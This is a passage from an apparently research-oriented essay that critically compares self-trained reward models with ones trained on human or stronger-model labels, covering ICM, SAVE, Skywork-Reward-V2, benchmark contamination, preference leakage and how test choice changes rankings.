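People can also communicate an unusual standard by writing it in the instructions, such as "prefer poems that mention the sun", instead of labelling examples. Wen and colleagues propose something like this for alignment, where people write the principles and ICM labels which answer follows each one better. This would replace thousands of annotations with a few sentences, provided that someone can state the standard and that the model applies it rather than a similar one. Wen and colleagues would still want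 people to check the model's interpretation.

### When another standard is easier to find

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether stating the standard is enough. They used bootstrapped prompting, as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, and several linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They did not run ICM or any fine-tuning method. They argue that the usual datasets are too easy for these methods in three ways: no other feature of the text stands out more than correctness, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer.

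They added a misleading feature to pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, by inserting a line in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

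In a dataset of politicians' statements, each statement had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. The methods found leaning when the prompt asked about it, but when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still produced labels that agreed better with leaning than with accuracy. Only ensembles of one kind of probe avoided this. So a written instruction can fail even when it names a concept that the model understands. On a similar test with rude and sexually explicit online comments, only bootstrapped prompting followed the instruction.

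Reward models are always at risk of rewarding length, a confident tone or flattery instead of quality, because these features are easy to detect in an answer and only loosely related to how good it is. If a self-trained reward model learns to reward one of them, its labels will still be consistent and its confidence high. Single human annotations might be much noisier and still be better training data, because on average they favor the better answer.

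Unequal numbers of right and wrong examples hurt performance mainly on a security task, where the models had to rank malicious sequences of ten computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a random malicious sequence ranks above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a trivially easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Oddly, on mathematics, two of the unsupervised probes worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

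This challenge matters less for preference pairs than for other judgments. Each Alpaca pair yields two opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, so the data are balanced however good or bad the answers are. When a judge has to decide whether a single answer is correct or safe, the data may be unbalanced.

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. They measured a method's confidence by the spread of its scores, and calculated what share of the total spread came from the mathematics. A method that treats both kinds of claim alike gets 50%, and every method without access to true labels scored below 60%. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised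 Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Preference data contain many questions with no objectively correct answer. Human annotators will at least disagree on them, which shows that the label is weak, whereas a coherent labeller gives a firm answer.

### When labels teach something new

Most comparisons that favour self-labelling use small training sets of around 2,000 examples. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their comparison with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the self-labelling methods improved much less, did not improve, or collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Labelling everything once in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still brought no gain. They did not run ICM at this size.

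They suggest that small fine-tuning runs mostly draw out what the model can already do, while larger ones teach it something new. If so, we should expect both the tie at 2,000 examples and the loss at 30,000. With 2,000 examples, any reasonable signal is enough to draw out a standard the model already has, so better labels add little. With more examples, the model begins to learn distinctions from correct labels that it could not draw before, and it cannot learn these from its own labels, however many it makes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports limits to scaling when models learn from rewards they generate themselves, and preliminary evidence that outside checks may avoid these limits.

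The Claude reward models show the same shift with production-grade human labels, which are presumably better than Alpaca's. ICM's 6% lead over 512 human labels on Claude 4 Sonnet came from a run with 5,000 unlabelled pairs. With only 512 pairs, ICM's average on RewardBench drops from 79% to 74%, which removes nearly all of that lead. Human supervision outperformed ICM when it also had 5,000 labels. On two difficult groups of test items, hard chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did not improve in this way with the same number of labels, and ICM did slightly better than human supervision on it. Good labels taught Sonnet a distinction it had not shown before, which Haiku apparently could not learn from them.

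## Comparison with reward models taught by a stronger model

A developer who can't afford good human labels can get labels from a stronger model instead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

Papers on self-trained reward models compare them with stronger models in two ways. Some train a second reward model on data from the stronger model and compare the two reward models. If both start from the same seed, this comparison shows whether a model's own labels can replace the stronger model's. Other papers test the stronger model itself on the benchmark, which helps a developer decide whether to use the self-trained model or simply prompt the stronger one, but gives little information about the labels.

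### What a teacher passes on

Most simply, a teacher model can judge which answer in each pair is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The student then learns the teacher's preferences, including its biases.

Lee and colleagues asked a language model which of two answers was better and recorded the probability of each reply. These probabilities contain more information than the model's choice alone. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6, a Bradley–Terry reward model matches that label when its scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a difference of 2.94. If the teacher reports only its choice, both pairs get the same label, and training keeps pushing both differences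 upwards. *RM-Distiller* (2026) similarly criticises the usual practice of treating the teacher as a "black-box classifier" and ignoring how strongly it prefers one answer.

A teacher can also write reasoning for a student judge to imitate, but a teacher that has seen the label or the competing answer may use information the student won't have. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the teacher therefore writes its criteria from the prompt alone and judges each answer without seeing the other. The preference label only determines which samples to keep. Even if humans supplied all the labels, the student would still learn its reasoning from a stronger model, so papers should report where the reasoning came from as well as who labelled the pairs.

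A stronger model can also influence a reward model through the answers it supplies. In SAVE, the method from *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the reward model grades answers that a separate policy writes. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 76.7% with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and 77.3% with the stronger Qwen3-4B. They suggest that stronger policies write more informative answers. With the weaker policy, accuracy on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human votes, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.

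Through all of this output, the student also learns indirectly from the human data behind the teacher's own training.

### Labels from a larger model and from an equal

Lee and colleagues at Google ran an early test of how much the labeller's strength matters. They trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models built on PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in its family. One reward model learned from human preferences and another from the preferences of PaLM 2 L, the largest. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a supervised baseline 73% of the time with human labels and 71% with model labels. When evaluators compared the two sets of summaries directly, they preferred each about equally often.

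The team then replaced the large labeller with PaLM 2 XS, which agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large model. The policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels, so a 15-point drop in label accuracy apparently lowered the win rate by about 3 points. The p-value for the difference in win rates was 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the labellers were equally useful. This evidence is too weak to establish a difference, but it doesn't show that the labellers are equally useful.

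Their handling of position bias, which was worse in the smaller models, may help explain this. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a labeller that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first produces a label of 0.5 for each answer. That does less harm than a confident mistake. The agreement figure doesn't reflect this difference because they converted every label into a plain choice before checking it.

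Lee and colleagues point out that this was not strict self-improvement, because the labeller was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, while the starting policy was PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on summaries. They tested a strict case on helpful dialogue, using one checkpoint as both the starting policy and the source of rewards. The checkpoint rated each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, replacing a trained reward model. Evaluators preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time.

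Direct rating also worked well on summaries. With PaLM 2 XS as the rater, the policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, 6 points more than when the same small model's labels were used to train a reward model. Its win rate against the baseline was also higher than that of the policy trained on the large model's labels, though the team reports no direct comparison of the two. How a developer uses a labeller can evidently matter as much as the labeller's size.

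### Better feedback or better answers

Researchers can also credit a stronger model's feedback with gains that training on its answers would have produced. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) observed that many open models were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on feedback from GPT-4. They asked whether the feedback itself caused the improvement.

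They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several base models on them. In the standard recipe, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. This usually raised its win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt. But imitating GPT-4's answers on every prompt, with no preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial answers, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

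This is surprising because GPT-4 also judged the final test, using the same instructions it had followed when giving feedback, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues offer a toy problem with 100 possible answers as an explanation. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on perfectly accurate labels for pairs of its own answers improves the student, but it still does worse than a student that copies the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly any good answers to reward. The toy problem differs slightly from the main experiment, in which one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 instead of the student, but those answers were still weaker than GPT-4's.

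Another experiment separated the effect of the base model from that of the answers. The team trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-4's preferences between answers that either model had written.

| Model trained | Pairs from Llama 7B | Pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The win rate changed by 23.5 points with a different base model and by 2.6 points, about the size of the sampling error, with a different source of answers. Sharma and colleagues trained chat models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so these numbers do not apply to reward-model accuracy. But if the base model matters this much, a comparison between a self-trained model and a distilled one on a different base is very weak evidence about the teacher's labels.

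### GPT-4o's labels against a model's own

Wen and colleagues tested ICM, their self-labelling method, by fine-tuning the same Llama models on labels from ICM and on labels from GPT-4o. Each GPT-4o label was the majority of ten verdicts on a training example. The table shows the fine-tuned models' accuracy, averaged over repeated runs.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Self-made labels |
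|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (preferences) | 65.5 (single annotators) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The labels Llama generated itself with ICM beat GPT-4o's on all four tasks, despite GPT-4o's "unfair advantages" in size and supervision, so those advantages cannot explain the result. If GPT-4o's labels had won, the cause could have been its size, its pretraining, or the human labels behind its post-training. It would then have been unclear whether self-labelling was a bad method or Llama was just a weaker labeller.

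The largest lead, 9 points on TruthfulQA, is the least trustworthy because ICM's consistency rule for that benchmark used information from the true answers, which gave the self-labelling side an advantage. The 2.8-point lead on Alpaca doesn't have this problem.

Even in that comparison, ICM beat only one way of using GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o no worked examples and describe no step to reconcile its judgments, whereas ICM labels the examples together and repairs contradictions. Taking ten votes reduces random variation, but if GPT-4o is biased towards the first or longer answer, the bias will probably affect all ten. Taking the majority also discards information about confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues nearly matched training on gold labels on Alpaca by making an untrained model's predictions consistent. The same step takes little compute and might have allowed GPT-4o to match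 ICM. Until someone tries it, a poor distillation method remains a plausible explanation for the result.

Wen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the human data in GPT-4o's post-training limits its judgment of helpfulness and harmlessness. They base this on GPT-4o's labels doing about as well on Alpaca as human ones. This is possible, but two models can both score 65% while making different mistakes. If the explanation is right, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels and the one trained on human labels should tend to fail on the same pairs. The existing models would be enough to check this.

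### A small judge against larger ones

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* uses stronger models only for comparison. The seed model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama, makes its own training pairs in two ways. For open-ended questions about an image, it writes a description and then a version with deliberate errors. In one example, a busy downtown of 40-storey towers becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one becomes the better answer in the pair, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the worse one.

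The judge then compares the two answers in both orders. Its reasoning enters the training data only if it picks the intended answer both times. At first 19% of the data passed this filter, and by the fourth round 43% did.

In the paper's detailed results, the judge beats GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 90-billion-parameter Llama in only one of eight categories, the general questions in VL-RewardBench. It scores 50.3% there, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4o, 43.4% for Claude and 42.6% for Llama. It scores lower than all three in the other seven categories, although the abstract describes it as often outperforming much larger models, including these three.

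Both benchmarks consist of pairs, so a judge that guesses would be right about half the time. The seed scored well below that on VL-RewardBench. After four rounds, the judge scores about 54%, only slightly better than chance, as do Claude and the 90-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4o scores 62.4%. Part of the improvement over the seed may come from removing a systematic error, such as a preference for one position, which the both-orders filter would help to correct. On the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, the judge barely improved, from 31.7% to 32.9%, still well below chance.

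The comparison uses the same test items for each model but controls for very little else. The researchers could test whether a model's own labels can replace a teacher's by training the 11-billion-parameter Llama on GPT-4o's judgments of the same pairs.

They also used the two test benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which matters because progress was uneven. The VL-RewardBench score was 52.1% after the second round, 48.8% after the third and 53.8% after the fourth. Stopping one round earlier would have produced a judge 5 points worse than Claude.

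In one experiment, the team compared label sources on the same seed by replacing the majority answers to the short-answer questions with the correct answers from the original datasets. Training on majority answers worked better, by 8.6% and 9.5% on the two most relevant groups of test items. This was partly because more of the majority-answer pairs passed the filter, and the lead shrank when the team equalised the amount of data.

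The filter keeps only pairs on which the judge already agrees with the label, so it removes the cases in which a correct answer would have changed the judge's verdict. For that reason, I would not read this result as evidence that correct answers are worse labels. A fairer test would use the outside labels to correct the judge.

### Human and model labels at scale

Externally supervised reward models can also be much stronger than a prompted GPT-4o. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both people and language models to clean a set of 40 million public preference pairs. Annotators first verified a small set of labels. Several strong language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human-verified ones, and looked for more pairs like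 those it got wrong.

For each pair the reward model misjudged, the team added up to eight similar pairs, depending on the size of the error. If the model gave the right answer a probability p above one half, the team added 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so it added four for a probability of 0.6 and one for 0.9. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered and relabelled the rest without further human work, leaving 26 million pairs for training.

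The table compares two of the resulting models with two prompted judges. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | Average | PPE Preference | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 70.9 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 85.8 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

A model with 0.6 billion parameters matches GPT-4o on average. A large general model is therefore not necessarily a good judge, which weakens any argument that relies on GPT-4o's size, including the one for ICM. GPT-4o also quickly becomes outdated as a comparison. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scores 86.2% on JudgeBench at its highest effort setting, which is higher than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 26 points higher than GPT-4o.

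For a developer who just wants the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 is a harder baseline for self-trained models to beat than GPT-4o. The self-trained judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* has 70 billion parameters and scores 88.3% on RewardBench, while Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 90.3%. The two also differ in seed model, data and age, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the labels.

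Liu and colleagues' own experiments are more informative about the labels. They started with a reward model trained on filtered data, then added a random sample of pairs and tried different ways of cleaning it. Cleaning by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human cleaning raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the result from language models alone. They compared these methods only in the first round, because repeating the whole process for each one would have been too slow.

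However, the annotators who produced the human labels could consult search engines and leading language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a language model's notes on what the user wanted, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included outside tools. The three sets of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before annotation had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be noise, and unaided people may have been hardly better than language models at this task.

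SAVE also builds on this mixed supervision, since it starts from the 3-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Its 1.3-point gain needed no new labels, but the starting model had already been trained on millions of labels from people and stronger models. Liu and colleagues' scores on the same six benchmarks average 76.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 85.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one, a difference seven times as large as SAVE's gain.

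### Can a student exceed its teacher?

Wang and colleagues justify SAVE partly by arguing that labels from a stronger judge "ultimately upper-bound" a reward model by the teacher's capability. This is true of a student that reproduces all of the teacher's verdicts, but for real students it depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

As with human annotators, random mistakes average out in training, but systematic ones don't. If a teacher has an 80% chance of being right on any pair, a student with enough data can learn to choose the better answer every time. If the teacher is always wrong on the 20% of pairs where the worse answer is longer, a student that learns this pattern will also be right on only 80% of pairs.

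Real teachers make both kinds of mistake. A student may also fail to copy a systematic mistake because its pretraining points to a better rule. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, a positive value of gap recovered means that the student beat its teacher. These values were usually small on preference data, so student reward models could beat their teachers, but usually not by much.

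A student reward model's lead over its teacher may also disappear on other kinds of preference. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from teachers with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then tests them under a shift in preferences. A student that beats its teacher only on familiar data may have learned to correct errors peculiar to that data.

Neither of the main results with GPT-4o shows whether a reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Wen and colleagues' table gives the accuracy of the students trained on GPT-4o's labels, but not the accuracy of the labels. The Skywork models beat GPT-4o on benchmarks, but they learned from several language models guided by human examples, and the benchmark table has no score for that combination.

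Besides judging answers, a teacher can write pairs of answers in which one is deliberately worse, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The labels then don't depend on the teacher's judgments.

The claim that a student cannot exceed its teacher is a bigger problem for self-training than for distillation. A reward model that labels its own data is its own teacher, so under such a ceiling it could never improve. SAVE's gain is evidence against a strict ceiling. Lower cost is a better argument for SAVE than the ceiling, because SAVE can grade new answers at every training step without paying for a stronger model.

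## How the choice of test changes the ranking

The same two reward models can rank in opposite orders on different tests. A reward model usually has an advantage when its training labels and the test's labels came from similar sources.

### Where a test's labels come from

| How the builders labelled the pairs | Example | Reward models this can favour |
|---|---|---|
| People voted for one of two answers | MT-Bench, PPE Preference | Models trained on similar votes, including any shared taste for length or style |
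| Annotators rated each answer and a formula combined the ratings | HelpSteer2 validation set | Models trained on HelpSteer2's other examples |
| A stronger model judged the answers | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | Models distilled from that judge or a relative of it |
| The builders made one answer worse on purpose | Parts of RewardBench | Models trained on pairs with the same kind of defect |
| Someone checked the final answer | GSM8K solutions | Neither side by much, but only some tasks have checkable answers |

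The ranking also depends on where a test's answers come from. If one strong model wrote most of the better answers, a reward model trained on that model's output can score well by recognising its style.

### The same judge on three tests

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues tested their self-trained judge on three sets of pairs with different kinds of labels.

| Test | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Total gain |
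|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer2 validation | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 5.5 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with humans | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 1.1 |

The judge scored 4 points higher than GPT-4 on RewardBench but 0.2 points lower on MT-Bench, where people had voted on the answers. Training rounds two to five raised its RewardBench score by 4.4 points but did not raise its MT-Bench score, and the fourth-round judge scored slightly below the seed model on MT-Bench.

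The RewardBench gain may be so large partly because the training pairs resemble the test pairs. About half of the gain comes from the Chat Hard group, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Part of Chat Hard comes from the LLMBar dataset, whose builders often created the worse answer by responding to a different but closely related instruction. Wang and colleagues made their training pairs in nearly the same way. Spotting an answer to the wrong question is useful, but people choosing between two chatbots rarely need to do it, because both have usually answered the right question.

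Most of the remaining gain comes from the Safety group, and little of that depends on safety data. Training on constructed pairs from coding prompts raised Safety from 69.2% to 85.3%. Training on human preferences about harmful requests raised it only slightly more, to 87.0%, and lowered Chat Hard to 55.4%. The seed model may have had a general fault as a judge, such as marking down refusals as unhelpful, that almost any judge training corrects.

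MT-Bench may also understate the improvement, because people disagree about which answer is better. Mahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that strong models agree with human preferences a little over 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other. If 81% is the highest score a judge can realistically reach, the seed started 3.2 points below it, and the judge's gain of 1.1 points was about a third of the possible improvement. But the score fell by 1.4 points between the third and fourth rounds, so a gain of that size is hard to distinguish from no gain.

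The HelpSteer2 result lies between the other two. HelpSteer2's labels are human ratings of ordinary answers, without planted defects, and the seed model had more room to improve. When Wang and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the better answer in both orders, accuracy rose 4.1 points, from 56.5% to 60.6%.

The judge trained on human labels has no reported scores on HelpSteer2 validation or MT-Bench, so it can be compared with the self-trained judge only on RewardBench, the test where self-training helped most. MT-Bench would have been a more neutral test than HelpSteer2 validation, which would probably favour the human-label judge because that judge was trained on data from the same annotation project.

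### Inside and outside the training data

*Generative Reward Models* shows how much a ranking can depend on whether the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Mahan and colleagues trained scalar models and generative judges on the same labels from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the scalar models scored about 94%, a judge trained on its own reasoning scored 90.2%, and the untrained judge scored 68.8%.

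On RewardBench's reasoning items, the judge trained on its own reasoning scored 87.2%, the untrained judge scored 76.6%, and the Bradley–Terry scalar model scored below chance. On the other items, the untrained judge scored highest at 78.0%, 3 points above the trained one. Each kind of reward model was therefore best on one of the three tests.

A similar reversal occurred in another experiment, which compared a model's own reasoning with a stronger model's. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on UltraFeedback for three rounds, varying only the source of the reasoning used in the first round. The judge wrote its own reasoning in later rounds.

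| Source of first-round reasoning | UltraFeedback, after three rounds | RewardBench, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge itself | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 71.7 | 78.3 |

A judge trained on reasoning from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback than a judge trained on its own reasoning, but 13.7 points lower on RewardBench. The two judges had nearly the same RewardBench score after one round of training, so the gap opened in later rounds. GPT-4's reasoning produced the best scores on both tests, but only when the judge then trained on its own output. A judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning throughout scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench.

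Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge can learn to imitate another model's reasoning on familiar examples but not on new ones, where its own reasoning diverges from the other model's. If so, in-distribution tests will tend to make distillation look better than it is. They are still the right tests for a developer whose reward model will only be used on one kind of prompt.

Every model in each experiment learned from the same dataset labels, so these experiments don't compare label sources. However, a difference in form alone was enough to reverse the ranking, and a self-trained judge and a scalar comparator also differ in form.

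### Test prompts in the training data

Overlap between training and test data can also distort a ranking. In 2024, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, found that developers had trained some of its top models on Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs, which contained prompts from the test. His counts, published on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, add up to 673 RewardBench prompts with a match in the Skywork data, about 23% of the benchmark. Of these, 530 concern mathematics or code.

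The overlap with the test seems to have been accidental. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote some of the Skywork prompts through Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write what a user might ask. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the test prompts, which Llama then reproduced.

When a self-trained reward model's seed writes the training prompts, those prompts could include test questions even if the developers never looked at the test. Starting the comparison model from the same seed would not remove this problem if that model learned from prompts that people wrote.

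The 673 matches do not measure how much the overlap raised any model's score. Lambert's script counts a match when two prompts share any run of seven words, so some matches may be stock phrases. It also compares only prompts, and the Skywork data could have paired a test prompt with answers quite different from the ones the reward model has to rank in the test.

Skywork responded by releasing v0.2 of the dataset, which leaves out 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the total. Skywork recommends this version to anyone who tests on RewardBench, and the RewardBench leaderboard now flags models known to have used the first version. (Skywork-Reward-V2 is a separate, later project.) This kind of overlap can hurt a self-trained model in a comparison as easily as help it, because the supervised model's score may be the inflated one.

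### Judges related to the training data

A test can favour one side even when it shares no text with the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the model that generated the training data is related to the model that judges the result. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B was then trained on each set of answers. These student models started out pretrained but with no instruction training, so they had not already learned from another chat model's answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students against one another on two sets of test questions.

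The team's leakage score compares the win rate that a judge gives its own student with the average of that rate and the rate the other judge gives the same student:

excess for student i = (win rate from judge i − average) / average

The score for a pair of models is the mean of the two excesses. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6% over the two tests. A score of that size would arise if each judge preferred its own student in about 62% of comparisons and the other judge preferred that student in about 38%. Two researchers running the same comparison with different judges could therefore report opposite winners.

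The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%. Repeating the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student gave the same pattern. The formula only measures disagreement between the judges, so a score near zero does not prove that they are unbiased. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same style, the score will not reflect it.

Leakage was worst with the smallest students. The team suggests that these students may learn little from their teacher except surface features such as formatting. Leakage also increased with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and it was strongest on subjective questions.

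Li, Sun and colleagues studied chat models, but the same effect could occur on a reward-model benchmark. A reward model distilled from GPT-4 has an advantage on pairs that GPT-4 labelled, even if people would have labelled them differently. A self-trained model has a similar advantage if the test labels came from a model related to its seed model. Labels based on human votes or checked answers avoid this problem.

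### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* is meant to fix several of these weaknesses. It uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from other evaluations, so a model is less likely to have already seen them. The test covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several acceptable answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* lists the test as having 1,824 items and as not yet saturated. It also provides results for each item, so researchers can check whether two reward models fail on the same ones.

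Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Both the harder prompts and the test format could contribute to the drop. Most items have one good answer and three worse ones, and the reward model must rank the good answer first. If a model has an 80% chance of ranking the good answer above any one alternative, and those chances are independent, it beats all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Guessing scores 25% on these items, compared with 50% on the first RewardBench, so raw scores on the two versions are not comparable.

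Rankings can also change. Fan and colleagues train reward models on web documents. They tested four of these models on both versions and ranked each among models of similar size.

| Seed | RewardBench | Rank | RewardBench 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 60.0 | 3 | 33.2 | 3 |
| Llama 3B | 65.6 | 4 | 36.2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 3 | 46.2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 18 | 57.0 | 5 |

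The 7-billion-parameter model rises from 18th to 5th, while both 3-billion-parameter models fall by five places. Some of this movement may occur because the leaderboards list different competitors, but it is still a reason for caution about claims that a method ranks "in the top ten for its size". The smallest model ranks third on both lists, but it scores only 10 points above guessing on one and 8 on the other.

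### Accuracy and usefulness

A more direct test is to use the reward model and see whether the answers improve. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on its benchmark correlate highly with performance in such uses. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* cites a correlation above 0.9 between generative judges' scores on VL-RewardBench and their accuracy at picking the best of several answers.

A correlation across many models mostly reflects the large differences between them. If one reward model scores 50% and another 85%, the second will almost certainly be more useful. But self-trained and supervised models often differ by only two or three points, and a benchmark can put many such pairs in the wrong order and still have a high overall correlation. When Li and colleagues tested their own small scoring layers, the benchmark ranking did not predict which would be better at choosing among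 16 answers.

They then retrained one of these layers on the policy's own outputs, labeled by inexpensive automatic checks. The new layer reduced false claims in image captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which counts mentions of objects absent from the image. But it scored lower than the original on every reward benchmark, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would have kept the less useful version.

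*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a milder case with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. A model trained without step labels or checks of the final answer may lag behind the best supervised models at locating errors, but it remains competitive when used to select solutions or to supply rewards in training. This suggests that a reward model can be useful without identifying the exact step that went wrong.

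An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why a more accurate reward model isn't always more useful. They trained one reward model with a small penalty on extreme scores and one without it. The table shows each model's largest gains, in points, over the same model before training. The last column gives the gain from using the reward model to choose among an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solutions to GSM8K problems.

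| | Mathematics | Safety | Other | RewardBench 2 overall | Choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| With penalty | 16.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

The model without the penalty had the higher peak in all three groups but was about half as useful. Its accuracy peaked with few candidates, then fell below random selection as the number grew. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising, then levelled off.

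Fan and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents abnormally high scores for wrong answers. In a benchmark of pairs, such a score counts as one error, however high it is, but in best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring answer, it decides the outcome. If 2% of wrong answers receive such a score, the chance that at least one does is 4% among two wrong answers and 48% among 32.

The summary measure for these tests is the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates, so it does not show the fall in accuracy as more candidates are added. Each reward model is scored at its best number of candidates, which a developer would have to find using correct answers.

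### Web-document reward models in use

Fan and colleagues also compared their reward models with Skywork-Reward-V2 by using them to choose among up to 32 answers from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then compared them as the source of rewards for training the two larger Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Fan and colleagues report substantial improvements in mathematics and say their models matched or exceeded strong supervised reward models of similar size.

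This result is impressive for a method that uses no preference labels, especially since the models it was compared with were trained on 26 million curated pairs. The test scored answers to mathematics problems for correctness, so the result does not depend on a related judge's preferences.

The comparison is less informative about the effect of the labels. The web-document model in the training experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the Skywork models started from Llama. The web documents were also about mathematics, whereas the Skywork models are generalists, so a match in mathematics may be due to the subject of the data rather than the labels. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human preferences about mathematics.

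### When almost any reward works

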